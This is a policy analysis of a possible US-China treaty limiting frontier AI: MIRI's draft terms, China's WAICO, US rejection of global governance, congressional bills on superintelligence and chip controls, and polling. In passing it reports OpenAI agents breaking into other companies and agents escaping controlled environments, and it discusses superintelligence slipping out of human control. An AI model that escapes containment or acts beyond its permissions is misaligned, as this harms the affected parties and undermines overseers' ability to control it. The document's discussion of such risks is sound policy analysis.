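Military sites would be harder still. The rules would cover every supercomputer, including those American laboratories use to simulate nuclear explosions. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Generals in both countries would probably insist on this, but a government would also be most likely to hide a banned project at such a site. Scher and colleagues recognise that exceptions could make the agreement look unfair.

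It is also unclear who would do the inspecting. Asia Society found that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models and that China has a similar problem.

The clause on the use of force would be very difficult to defend in either capital. China would have to promise not to retaliate if the United States, relying on its own intelligence, bombed a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and the United States would have to promise the same about a data centre in Virginia. Neither promise seems likely to survive a real attack. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would act against a threatening data centre whatever the treaty's terms. They argue that written conditions would reduce the risk of abuse by requiring an attacker to explain itself publicly, hit only the facilities involved and stop once the threat had gone.

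Inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the separate arrangement under which international nuclear inspectors already visit Taiwan. The two-member council might also embarrass Chinese diplomats, who say the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

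A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to destroy its large clusters and chipmaking machines or put them under the council's control. This condition should appeal to Chinese officials who remember Trump abandoning the Iran nuclear agreement. The United States would give up far more than China by withdrawing, because it has far more chips, so Washington would probably demand an easier exit.

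Beijing might also doubt that a US president who wanted to leave the treaty would obey its exit rules. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention a stronger safeguard, switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the mere suspicion that its chips had such a switch.

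### Whether fear of losing control could make the terms acceptable

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to accept their terms today, but they believe leaders would accept them if they understood the danger. A superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the country that built it as much as its rivals, so winning the race would be no advantage. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough, because governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power.

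The strength of this argument depends on how likely each leader thinks losing control of superintelligence is. Suppose a government values reaching superintelligence first at 1, losing control of it at −10, and keeping the agreement at 0. If the chance of losing control is *p*, secretly building superintelligence while the other country keeps its word has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. A leader who puts the risk at 2 percent would therefore expect to gain from cheating, while one who puts it at 10 percent would expect to lose.

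Intrusive inspections are most useful when both leaders are worried enough to want an agreement but can't tell how worried the other side is. Leaders who weren't frightened would never sign, and if both were badly frightened and each knew the other was, they would need few inspections.

Neither leader has publicly described the risk as nearly that high. Trump first called the warnings a hoax and later promised guardrails without defining them, and Xi has spoken of human control without saying how likely AI is to escape it. Trump's rejection of any global mechanism to control AI also seems to rule out MIRI's technical body. Both leaders may be more worried in private, but an American president would have to defend the treaty in public.

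Some members of both houses of Congress had asked what legislation would help before MIRI published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of its treaty text. Their requests do not show that they would vote to allow Chinese inspectors.

Fear of catastrophe might not lead to this kind of treaty. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. Yet Amodei opposes a pause, and in May 2026 his company, Anthropic, called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Someone who fears both superintelligence and the Chinese Communist Party may decide that it is safest to build superintelligence first, with time to spare. Scher and colleagues answer that building it first would not help, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe.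 Whether fear favours a treaty or a longer lead therefore depends partly on whether superintelligence can be made safe, which researchers haven't settled.

A crisis might change leaders' minds. MIRI argues that governments' will to act often appears suddenly, and Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. The events of 2026 give this view only limited support. After the accident with OpenAI's agents in July, the two governments agreed on an incident channel but not on computing limits. But that accident did far less harm than the disasters MIRI has in mind, and a worse one might have more effect.

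MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. It suggests that they start by tracking chips in their own countries and promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Next they would open secure channels, share some information about their most capable systems and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspections together only after these steps.

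The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but by December 2026 the two governments hadn't made the promise about infrastructure. Advance notice of training runs would be a modest next step because neither country would have to give up any computing power. It would still be uncomfortable, since American labs would tell Beijing when to expect their next models and Chinese labs would reveal how much compute they had managed to obtain.

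## China's proposed world AI organisation and the politics behind it

The Chinese government's own proposals are far less demanding than the draft treaties, which were written by researchers outside government. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China has since signed up dozens of countries to WAICO, but it has published nothing about either proposal that would limit AI development.

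### What the proposals would do

Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for more data centres, open-source software, shared data and wider use of AI in fields from farming to health care. It also asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which surely includes the American chip controls. The provisions closest to a US-China agreement on limits are these:

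| What the plan calls for | What a limit would also need |
| --- | --- |
| A system for testing AI risks | A test result that would stop a release |
| Sharing information about safety threats and preparing for emergencies | A duty to report, with a deadline |
| Platforms on which countries recognise each other's safety assessments | A right to repeat the other country's tests |
| A common standard for computing power | A maximum amount of it |

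The plan does not cap, slow or pause AI development, and it gives nobody a right to inspect anything, so a government could carry it out in full while its companies trained ever larger models. It calls for a common standard for computing power to help countries build more of it, though such a standard might one day help negotiators define a cap.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The ministry describes an independent organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together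 and support open-source AI. Neither description mentions inspections, limits on AI development or a power to penalise members.

WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although Beijing says the UN should be the main forum for governing AI. Chinese officials had called the new body a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres seemed content with that. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023.

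The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Serbia, according to the full list in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country joined. Iran, Vietnam and three others signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total later reached 38.

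It is unclear whether the agreement was in force by early December. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says it would take effect on 26 November, but a Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect that day, so the date may belong only to the decree. The members have at least met in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at the meeting and complained about restrictions on technology.

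China is the only WAICO member whose companies build models near the frontier. A ceiling adopted by WAICO would therefore restrain Chinese labs and hardly anybody else, so Beijing has no reason to propose one there. The other members mostly want access to AI. When the UN consulted governments, companies and other groups before its own AI dialogue in July 2026, only the governments put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Xi responded to the demand for capacity by promising developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years (*What is WAICO?*, Financial Express).

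Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO so far mostly groups together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She notes that little is known about its funding or how it will work. She also suggests that WAICO could make the world safer by getting members to test Chinese models more rigorously, since several studies have found that these models' safeguards are easier to break than those of Western models.

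### Washington's rejection of international control

In its AI Action Plan, published three days before China made these proposals, the Trump administration told officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) observes that the plan's section on diplomacy offered little else.

At a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, speakers warned that its misuse could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Axios (2025) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue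 on AI Governance Reveals*. Yet a day earlier, Trump had promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The administration was thus willing, at least in a speech, to support international checks on weapons but not on AI itself.

Kratsios gave fuller reasons in New Delhi in February 2026, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Totally Rejects Global AI Governance*. He argued that bureaucracy would slow the adoption of AI, that centralised control could become tyrannical, and that rules based on speculative risks protect established companies and shut out developing countries. Chinese critics later made much the same complaint about protecting established companies when they attacked Amodei. In July Washington sent a White House adviser, but no senior official, to the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva.

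The American position had not softened by September 2026, even after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that there was no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just asked the same meeting for international cooperation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

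These statements contain two objections, one to foreign control and one to slowing down. The objection to foreign control needn't prevent a deal with China, because Beijing doesn't want foreigners regulating its companies either. Kratsios told other governments to regulate AI for their own people, as Americans would for theirs. In October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said every country had a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently and to follow a path suited to its own conditions, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*. Both positions are compatible with parallel national rules. But the American objection to slowing down would rule out any agreed limit on AI development, whatever the forum, including a private meeting of the two presidents.

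China has sounded more open. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as "not opposed to international oversight of the technology" within the UN. Beijing risks little by taking this position while Washington is certain to refuse, and it could veto anything the Security Council tried to impose on it. Saying which Chinese data centres UN officials could visit would be a much stronger sign of openness.

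Washington has its own group of countries, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. It had 24 signatories by June. At its summit that month, Jacob Helberg, the official who presented a declaration on AI, said governments should see AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily restriction, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries signed a statement on AI with the United States there, but this statement doesn't limit development either.

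Some countries see no need to choose between the two groups. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and helped found WAICO in July. But American chip policy may help Beijing recruit members. In November the Commerce Department began requiring chip licenses for five countries, three of which (Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil) are founding members of WAICO.

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join the organisation, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. He is very unlikely to have expected it to accept, because the United States would be joining a Shanghai-based body, many of whose members resent US export controls, and would get no promise about Chinese models in return.

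Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a non-binding pledge that six countries and ten companies made on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China had already agreed to warn each other of incidents, so the pledge's content probably wasn't the main obstacle. Washington dislikes almost all multilateral AI rules. China's absence is harder to explain, but it may have stayed out only because it had no part in drafting the text.

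### Growth, open models and domestic rules

At home, China's leaders treat AI mainly as a source of economic growth. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published "AI Plus", a plan to bring AI into every major industry. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In October the Party's leaders adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). The recommendations include full implementation of AI Plus, "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other technologies, and better AI laws and ethical rules.

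These goals fit Chan's view that Chinese policymakers care most about putting AI to use. A ceiling somewhat above the level of China's best model would still allow that. But China could not accept limits on better chips, such as those in MIRI's draft, without abandoning one of the plan's main aims. The UN's scientific panel found in July that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent. Chinese planners would want to narrow that gap before any freeze.

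Open-weight models are part of the same strategy. The economist Alicia García Herrero, also quoted by CEIAS, says that China hopes to make its open models the world's default, especially in poorer countries, and so reduce what American companies can charge for closed ones. Beijing would therefore lose influence abroad if both countries banned the publication of powerful models. But the strategy earns Chinese labs almost no profit, because nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can download. Some labs might privately welcome a rule that made them keep their best models closed, since they could then sell access.

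China already regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some respects. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers should be acceptable. The first category of forbidden answers is political and includes calls to overthrow the socialist system.

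This system gives Beijing a way to stop an unsafe model from reaching the public, which a US president largely lacks. But the 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a lab that trained a far more capable model for its own use. A limit on training would need a new rule, although the Party could impose one much faster than Congress could pass a law.

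### AI as a danger to the Party

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in September 2026 that criticised foreign restrictions on technology and treated AI as a danger to Party rule. His ministry is responsible for political security and catching foreign spies, so the article matters more than an academic's opinion would. It shows that a senior security official can see AI as a threat and still regard American chip controls as hostile.

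A government that fears for its survival has a selfish reason to control AI, and selfish reasons tend to last longer than diplomatic ones. The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no army, company or church in China can act independently of it, and it is unlikely to treat AI differently. If its leaders believed that a Chinese lab was about to build a system nobody could control, they would probably stop the lab whatever the United States did.

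But the Party's idea of danger differs from the one behind most American proposals. An American safety tester would worry more about a model that never criticises the Party but will help a user design a pathogen than about one that refuses to help with weapons but discusses the 1989 Tiananmen killings freely. A Chinese censor might well ban the second model. An obedient American model could also frighten Chen's ministry, because American spies could use it to break into Chinese networks or spread dissent. Agreeing that AI must stay under human control would not address that fear. The fear also gives the ministry a reason besides espionage to keep American inspectors out of Chinese data centres.

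### What Chinese people and experts think

Surveys suggest that the Chinese public is very optimistic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. There is little sign of public pressure on the Chinese government to slow AI development.

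The survey is weak evidence about support for limits on AI, though. Ipsos asked about products and services, and someone who likes a translation app might still want a cap on the most powerful models. Ipsos also warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated or wealthy than the population. The sample may leave out workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI.

Fear can also distort the answers. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* In a list experiment, some people receive a list of harmless statements and others receive the same list plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single one, but the difference between the groups' averages shows what share agree with the sensitive one. More than 90 percent of respondents supported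 the Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in the list experiments. Questions about AI are less dangerous to answer, so fear probably distorts those answers less. The distortion could grow if Xi signed an agreement and surveys asked whether people approved of his decision.

Some eminent Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In October 2025 both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

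Yao's views don't seem to have harmed him. Xi sent him a letter of praise three months after the Beijing meeting, though it concerned his years of teaching at Tsinghua University. The authorities evidently tolerate warnings about AI as a danger to everyone. They would be less likely to tolerate a scientist who called the Party's own use of AI the danger, or who said that China should slow down before the United States did. Published opinion therefore probably understates how much Chinese experts disagree with official policy, and outsiders can't tell which direction most of the hidden disagreement takes.

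### Safety or standing

Beijing might have made its proposals because it wants to cooperate on safety, or because it wants more international standing and looser American controls.

Basu favours something close to the second explanation. He argues that China wants to spread norms that put state control ahead of individual rights, and that it will use WAICO to agree positions with friendly countries before UN meetings. China already leads a group of 80 countries and UN bodies that works on AI capacity. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus. Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept" when he opened the Shanghai conference in 2026. The Business Times calls this a clear rebuke of American policy.

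China's weak safety institutions fit this explanation too. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that China's AI Safety and Development Association had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Signatories promise to say what level of risk would make them stop developing a model. Compliance was patchy in other countries as well, so this doesn't show that Chinese companies were unusually insincere.

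Other evidence suggests real concern about safety. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with the results of its own tests. Beijing also agreed to the incident channel, although it gained no relief from chip controls. Its reported plan to keep China's most capable models closed would be a greater sacrifice, because it would weaken the open-model strategy, but the reported motive was national security more than cooperation.

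Beijing wants looser American export controls, but its limits on purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips suggest that it isn't proposing world AI bodies just to get more chips. It may care more about persuading other countries that the controls are illegitimate.

China's desire for standing explains WAICO better than concern about safety does, because the organisation gives China a headquarters, partners and customers but does little about dangerous models. Concern about safety better explains the bilateral talks and some of China's domestic rules. A government can want both, and China's desire for standing might even help an American negotiator. Washington could treat Beijing as an equal in writing a rule without giving up any chips, and Chinese officials could present such a rule at home as proof that the United States could not govern AI alone. However, many in Washington would see that recognition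 as a concession in itself.

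## What Congress and American voters would accept

Members of Congress have proposed stopping development of the most advanced AI and, separately, keeping more American chips out of China. The chip bills have won large bipartisan votes, while the main bill against superintelligence was still in committee in November 2026. Neither proposal depends on an agreement with Beijing, but both would change what a president could offer China.

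### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump met Xi at the White House. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban any system that beats people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. That threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but a data centre with 10,000 H100s would still reach it in about 12 days.

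The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with one of six "precursor" traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said existing models could already automate research. By their own account, then, American labs would have to give up models they use every day. An American who downloaded a Chinese open-weight model with the same ability would apparently break the law too. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

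The bill deals with other countries much more briefly. According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would commit the United States to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use policies "such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The summary doesn't mention China. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence.

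The American pause would begin whether or not China agreed to one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a similar objection in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), arguing that the bill would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. The objection has some merit, because setting up a department and writing its rules would probably take longer than the American lead would last.

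Still, Chinese officials might take the bill's statutory ban more seriously than Trump's promises, since only Congress can repeal a law. They would probably like the export controls much less, because the US could justify almost any restriction on China's chips as part of a foreign policy of preventing superintelligence.

An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), linked chips to safety more directly. Introduced in March, it would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safety laws. Summaries of the bill say it would also bar exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. In principle China could then gain access to chips by regulating AI, though Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests it wouldn't concede much to get them.

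Casar is now promoting a narrower measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he said it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even get some Republican votes. In his second letter, Amodei asked for American speed limits with much the same purpose. A law like this would give American negotiators a specific rule to ask China to match. But according to Reason, the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it. The two governments would need a definition before either could accuse the other of breaking the rule.

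### The bills to tighten chip controls

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published eight findings on how China obtains American AI technology. It found that China lawfully buys large amounts of chipmaking equipment and many advanced chips, and rents others through the cloud. Chinese companies also buy parts and repairs to keep restricted machines running, order chips through shell companies, smuggle finished chips, and use fraudulent accounts to copy American models. The committee also found that penalties are too weak to deter violations.

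Some of the evidence also bears on whether Congress would trust an agreement with inspections. To check where a chipmaking machine ended up, American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort them during the visit. MIRI's draft treaty would give inspectors access within 24 hours. The committee also describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million components for a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. An inspector relying on TSMC's order book would have attributed those components to Sophgo.

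All eight recommendations would tighten controls, strengthen enforcement or increase penalties, and none concerns talks with China about AI safety. The committee endorsed several bills, including the first two in this table.

| Bill | Main effect | Lead sponsor | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Requires licenses for advanced chips going to China and lets Congress block them | Brian Mast, Republican | A House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026; a Senate version went to committee in April |
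| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department control rented chips as it does exports | Mike Lawler, Republican | The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026; not yet law |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Jim Banks, Republican | The Senate put it in its 2025 defence bill, but the final bill left it out |
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act | Bars Americans from advancing AI in China | Josh Hawley, Republican | Went to a Senate committee in January 2025 |

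The Chip Security Act has advanced furthest in Congress and may soon pass as part of this year's defence bill. The committee also backed the MATCH Act, which would restrict access to key chipmaking tools across all of China, and the SCALE Act, which would tie chip exports to how many comparable chips China can make itself.

These votes show that members of both parties favour being tough on China, but not how far Congress would defy the White House and Nvidia. Both opposed the GAIN AI Act, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill even though the Senate had adopted it.

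Several of the bills would limit what the president could offer China on his own. The STOP Shells Act, which the committee also supports, would write into law the Affiliates Rule that Trump suspended to get the Busan truce. If the rule had been law in October 2025, he would have needed Congress to suspend it, unless the law let him waive it. U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would have a similar effect on chip sales. It has Senate sponsors from both parties, so opposition to such a sale would not necessarily follow party lines.

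By Putnam's logic, such laws might strengthen a president's bargaining position with Beijing, but only if Chinese officials believed that Congress would lift the controls in return for a generous offer, and the committee's report contains no evidence that it would.

Hawley's bill could also affect the sharing of safety techniques, the least demanding kind of cooperation. The bill's stated purpose is to stop Americans from "advancing artificial intelligence capabilities" within China (U.S. Congress, 2025). That might cover an engineer who taught a Chinese lab a safety technique that also made its models a little better. Sheehan would like Americans to share such techniques.

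### Who would support or oppose a deal

Before the September summit, several members of Congress asked Trump for more than talks. Sanders urged him to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, said that the country "urgently" needed "an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards", as Roll Call reports. His request went beyond the committee's April report, which had not recommended such an agreement. Earlier that month, a bipartisan group of ten House members had asked their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills after agents escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

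Democrats who criticised the summit wanted Trump to release $15 billion in security assistance for Taiwan and warned him against loosening chip controls, according to DNA India. The complaints it describes were not about his refusal to negotiate limits. Trump had called a delayed arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip". A Democrat could consistently want a safety agreement and object to trading Taiwan's weapons or Nvidia's chips for it.

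A deal that relaxed chip controls would probably meet the widest opposition. Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June that the United States could extend its lead by denying China American chips. Blumenthal, a Democrat, had earlier expected even talks to lead to theft. The Semiconductor Industry Association would have reason to support looser controls, but it could deliver few votes.

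Sacks and ITIF would object that limits on American labs help China, and investors would worry about the data centres they have financed. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports that AI companies spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections. But the industry is divided. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all called for a slowdown, and some employees went further. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill.

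Supporters of limits might include progressives, Democrats such as Khanna who want inspections, and some right-wing populists. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, have both campaigned against data centres. That alliance would be much harder to keep together for an agreement with Beijing, because Bannon is one of the Chinese Communist Party's fiercest American critics. Hawley would also be hard to win over. In 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of advanced models, so he accepts rules on American companies, but his other bill would cut Chinese AI off from American help.

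Some members of Congress who would vote for limits on AI at home would not vote for a deal with China. Negotiators might do best with an agreement in which each country adopts its own rule, the United States passes its rule first as ordinary domestic law, and no AI chips change hands. Hawkish members could then vote for the rule because they distrust AI companies, without having to say they trust China.

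Trump might also find it easier to defend a deal than a Democratic president would. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, a 2019 paper by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, found in survey experiments that hawkish leaders lose less support at home than doves do when they are conciliatory. Trump's record on chip sales may weaken that advantage, since critics in both parties already consider him too willing to bargain.

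### What the midterms changed

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They take control on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then expires, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs, as will the sponsors of the chip bills.

The new majority will choose which bills reach a vote and who chairs the committees. In September, Sanders and Casar said their ban should be a top priority if Democrats won. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for the same pause, federal regulation and permanent ban. If Democratic leaders keep the Select Committee, Khanna or another Democrat will run it, and it could hold hearings on how inspections might work as well as on smuggling.

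However, the majority can't pass limits alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Casar's narrower bill therefore seems a more realistic test than the full ban, especially if Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" makes Republicans less nervous about voting for it.

The election may have narrowed what Trump can offer on chips. Republican committee chairs had already resisted some sales, and Democrats have the added motive of embarrassing a Republican president. They could demand the records behind the H200 licenses or add restrictions to next year's defence bill.

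Local ballot results suggest that AI had become an issue for many voters, though their concerns may have differed from Sanders's. Landes cites a count of about 45 ballot measures on data centres, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. The campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A voter who blocks a data centre in one county hasn't endorsed limits on the pace of AI development, and the company can build elsewhere. The results still weaken the claim that politicians who restrain the industry will suffer for it at the next election.

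### What polls can say about an agreement

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about AI and about China separately. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast, but a person could hold that view and still oppose slowing down unless China did the same.

The Los Angeles Times reported in September that a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey had found majority support for friendly engagement and cooperation with China. In the July 2025 survey, more than 2,000 adults chose between that and actively working to limit the growth of China's power. Fifty-three percent chose cooperation, up from 40 percent the year before. The question didn't mention AI, and people may have been thinking of tariffs.

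In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that works on technology competition. Given a choice, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent wanted to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Yet 79 percent also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most respondents must have held both views, which are much more compatible with an agreement that slows AI development but preserves the American lead than with a cap on AI capabilities that eliminates it.

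Mentioning China seems to make Americans somewhat less cautious, but the evidence is weak. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, polled about 1,000 Americans. Three-quarters of Democrats and of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. When another question offered outpacing China as an option, 23 percent chose it, while 50 percent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system.

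Support for caution was therefore lower in the question that named China, but the cautious option also changed, from keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and adversaries to preventing every country from building powerful AI. To isolate the effect of naming China, a pollster would have to give two random halves of a sample the same proposal and mention China to only one. The 50 percent also endorsed American enforcement, which Beijing would call containment, so their answer doesn't show support for an agreement that binds both countries.

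None of these questions was about a US-China limit on AI or its terms. Someone who likes the idea might change their mind on hearing that Chinese inspectors would visit a data centre in Virginia or that American inspectors would visit one in Shanghai. The 2024 and 2025 polls also predate the escape of OpenAI's agents and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Polls make it somewhat easier politically for a president to negotiate, but they can't show which agreement the public would still support once opponents began advertising against it.

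### A divided administration and a president who can act alone

Trump's advisers disagree about AI rules and chips. Sacks wanted few rules for American companies and supported chip sales to China, while Bessent favours modest guardrails and reportedly pushed through the November rule on rented chips. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials had persuaded Trump not to offer Xi Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips at Busan.

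Bessent's approach has had the most influence on policy in recent months, according to the Los Angeles Times. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. ExecutiveGov reports that Trump has since announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy. If the czar shared Sacks's views, Bessent could end up negotiating guardrails with He Lifeng that the White House didn't want to apply at home.

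Trump can settle these arguments himself, at least for a while. Without a vote in Congress, he could make a political commitment on AI and order agencies to warn Beijing of incidents, exchange test methods or grant chip licenses. To slow American labs without a new law, he would probably have to persuade them to slow down voluntarily. Their leaders have said they want a slowdown, which makes a voluntary one less far-fetched than it was a year ago, but it would last only as long as every leading company kept to it.

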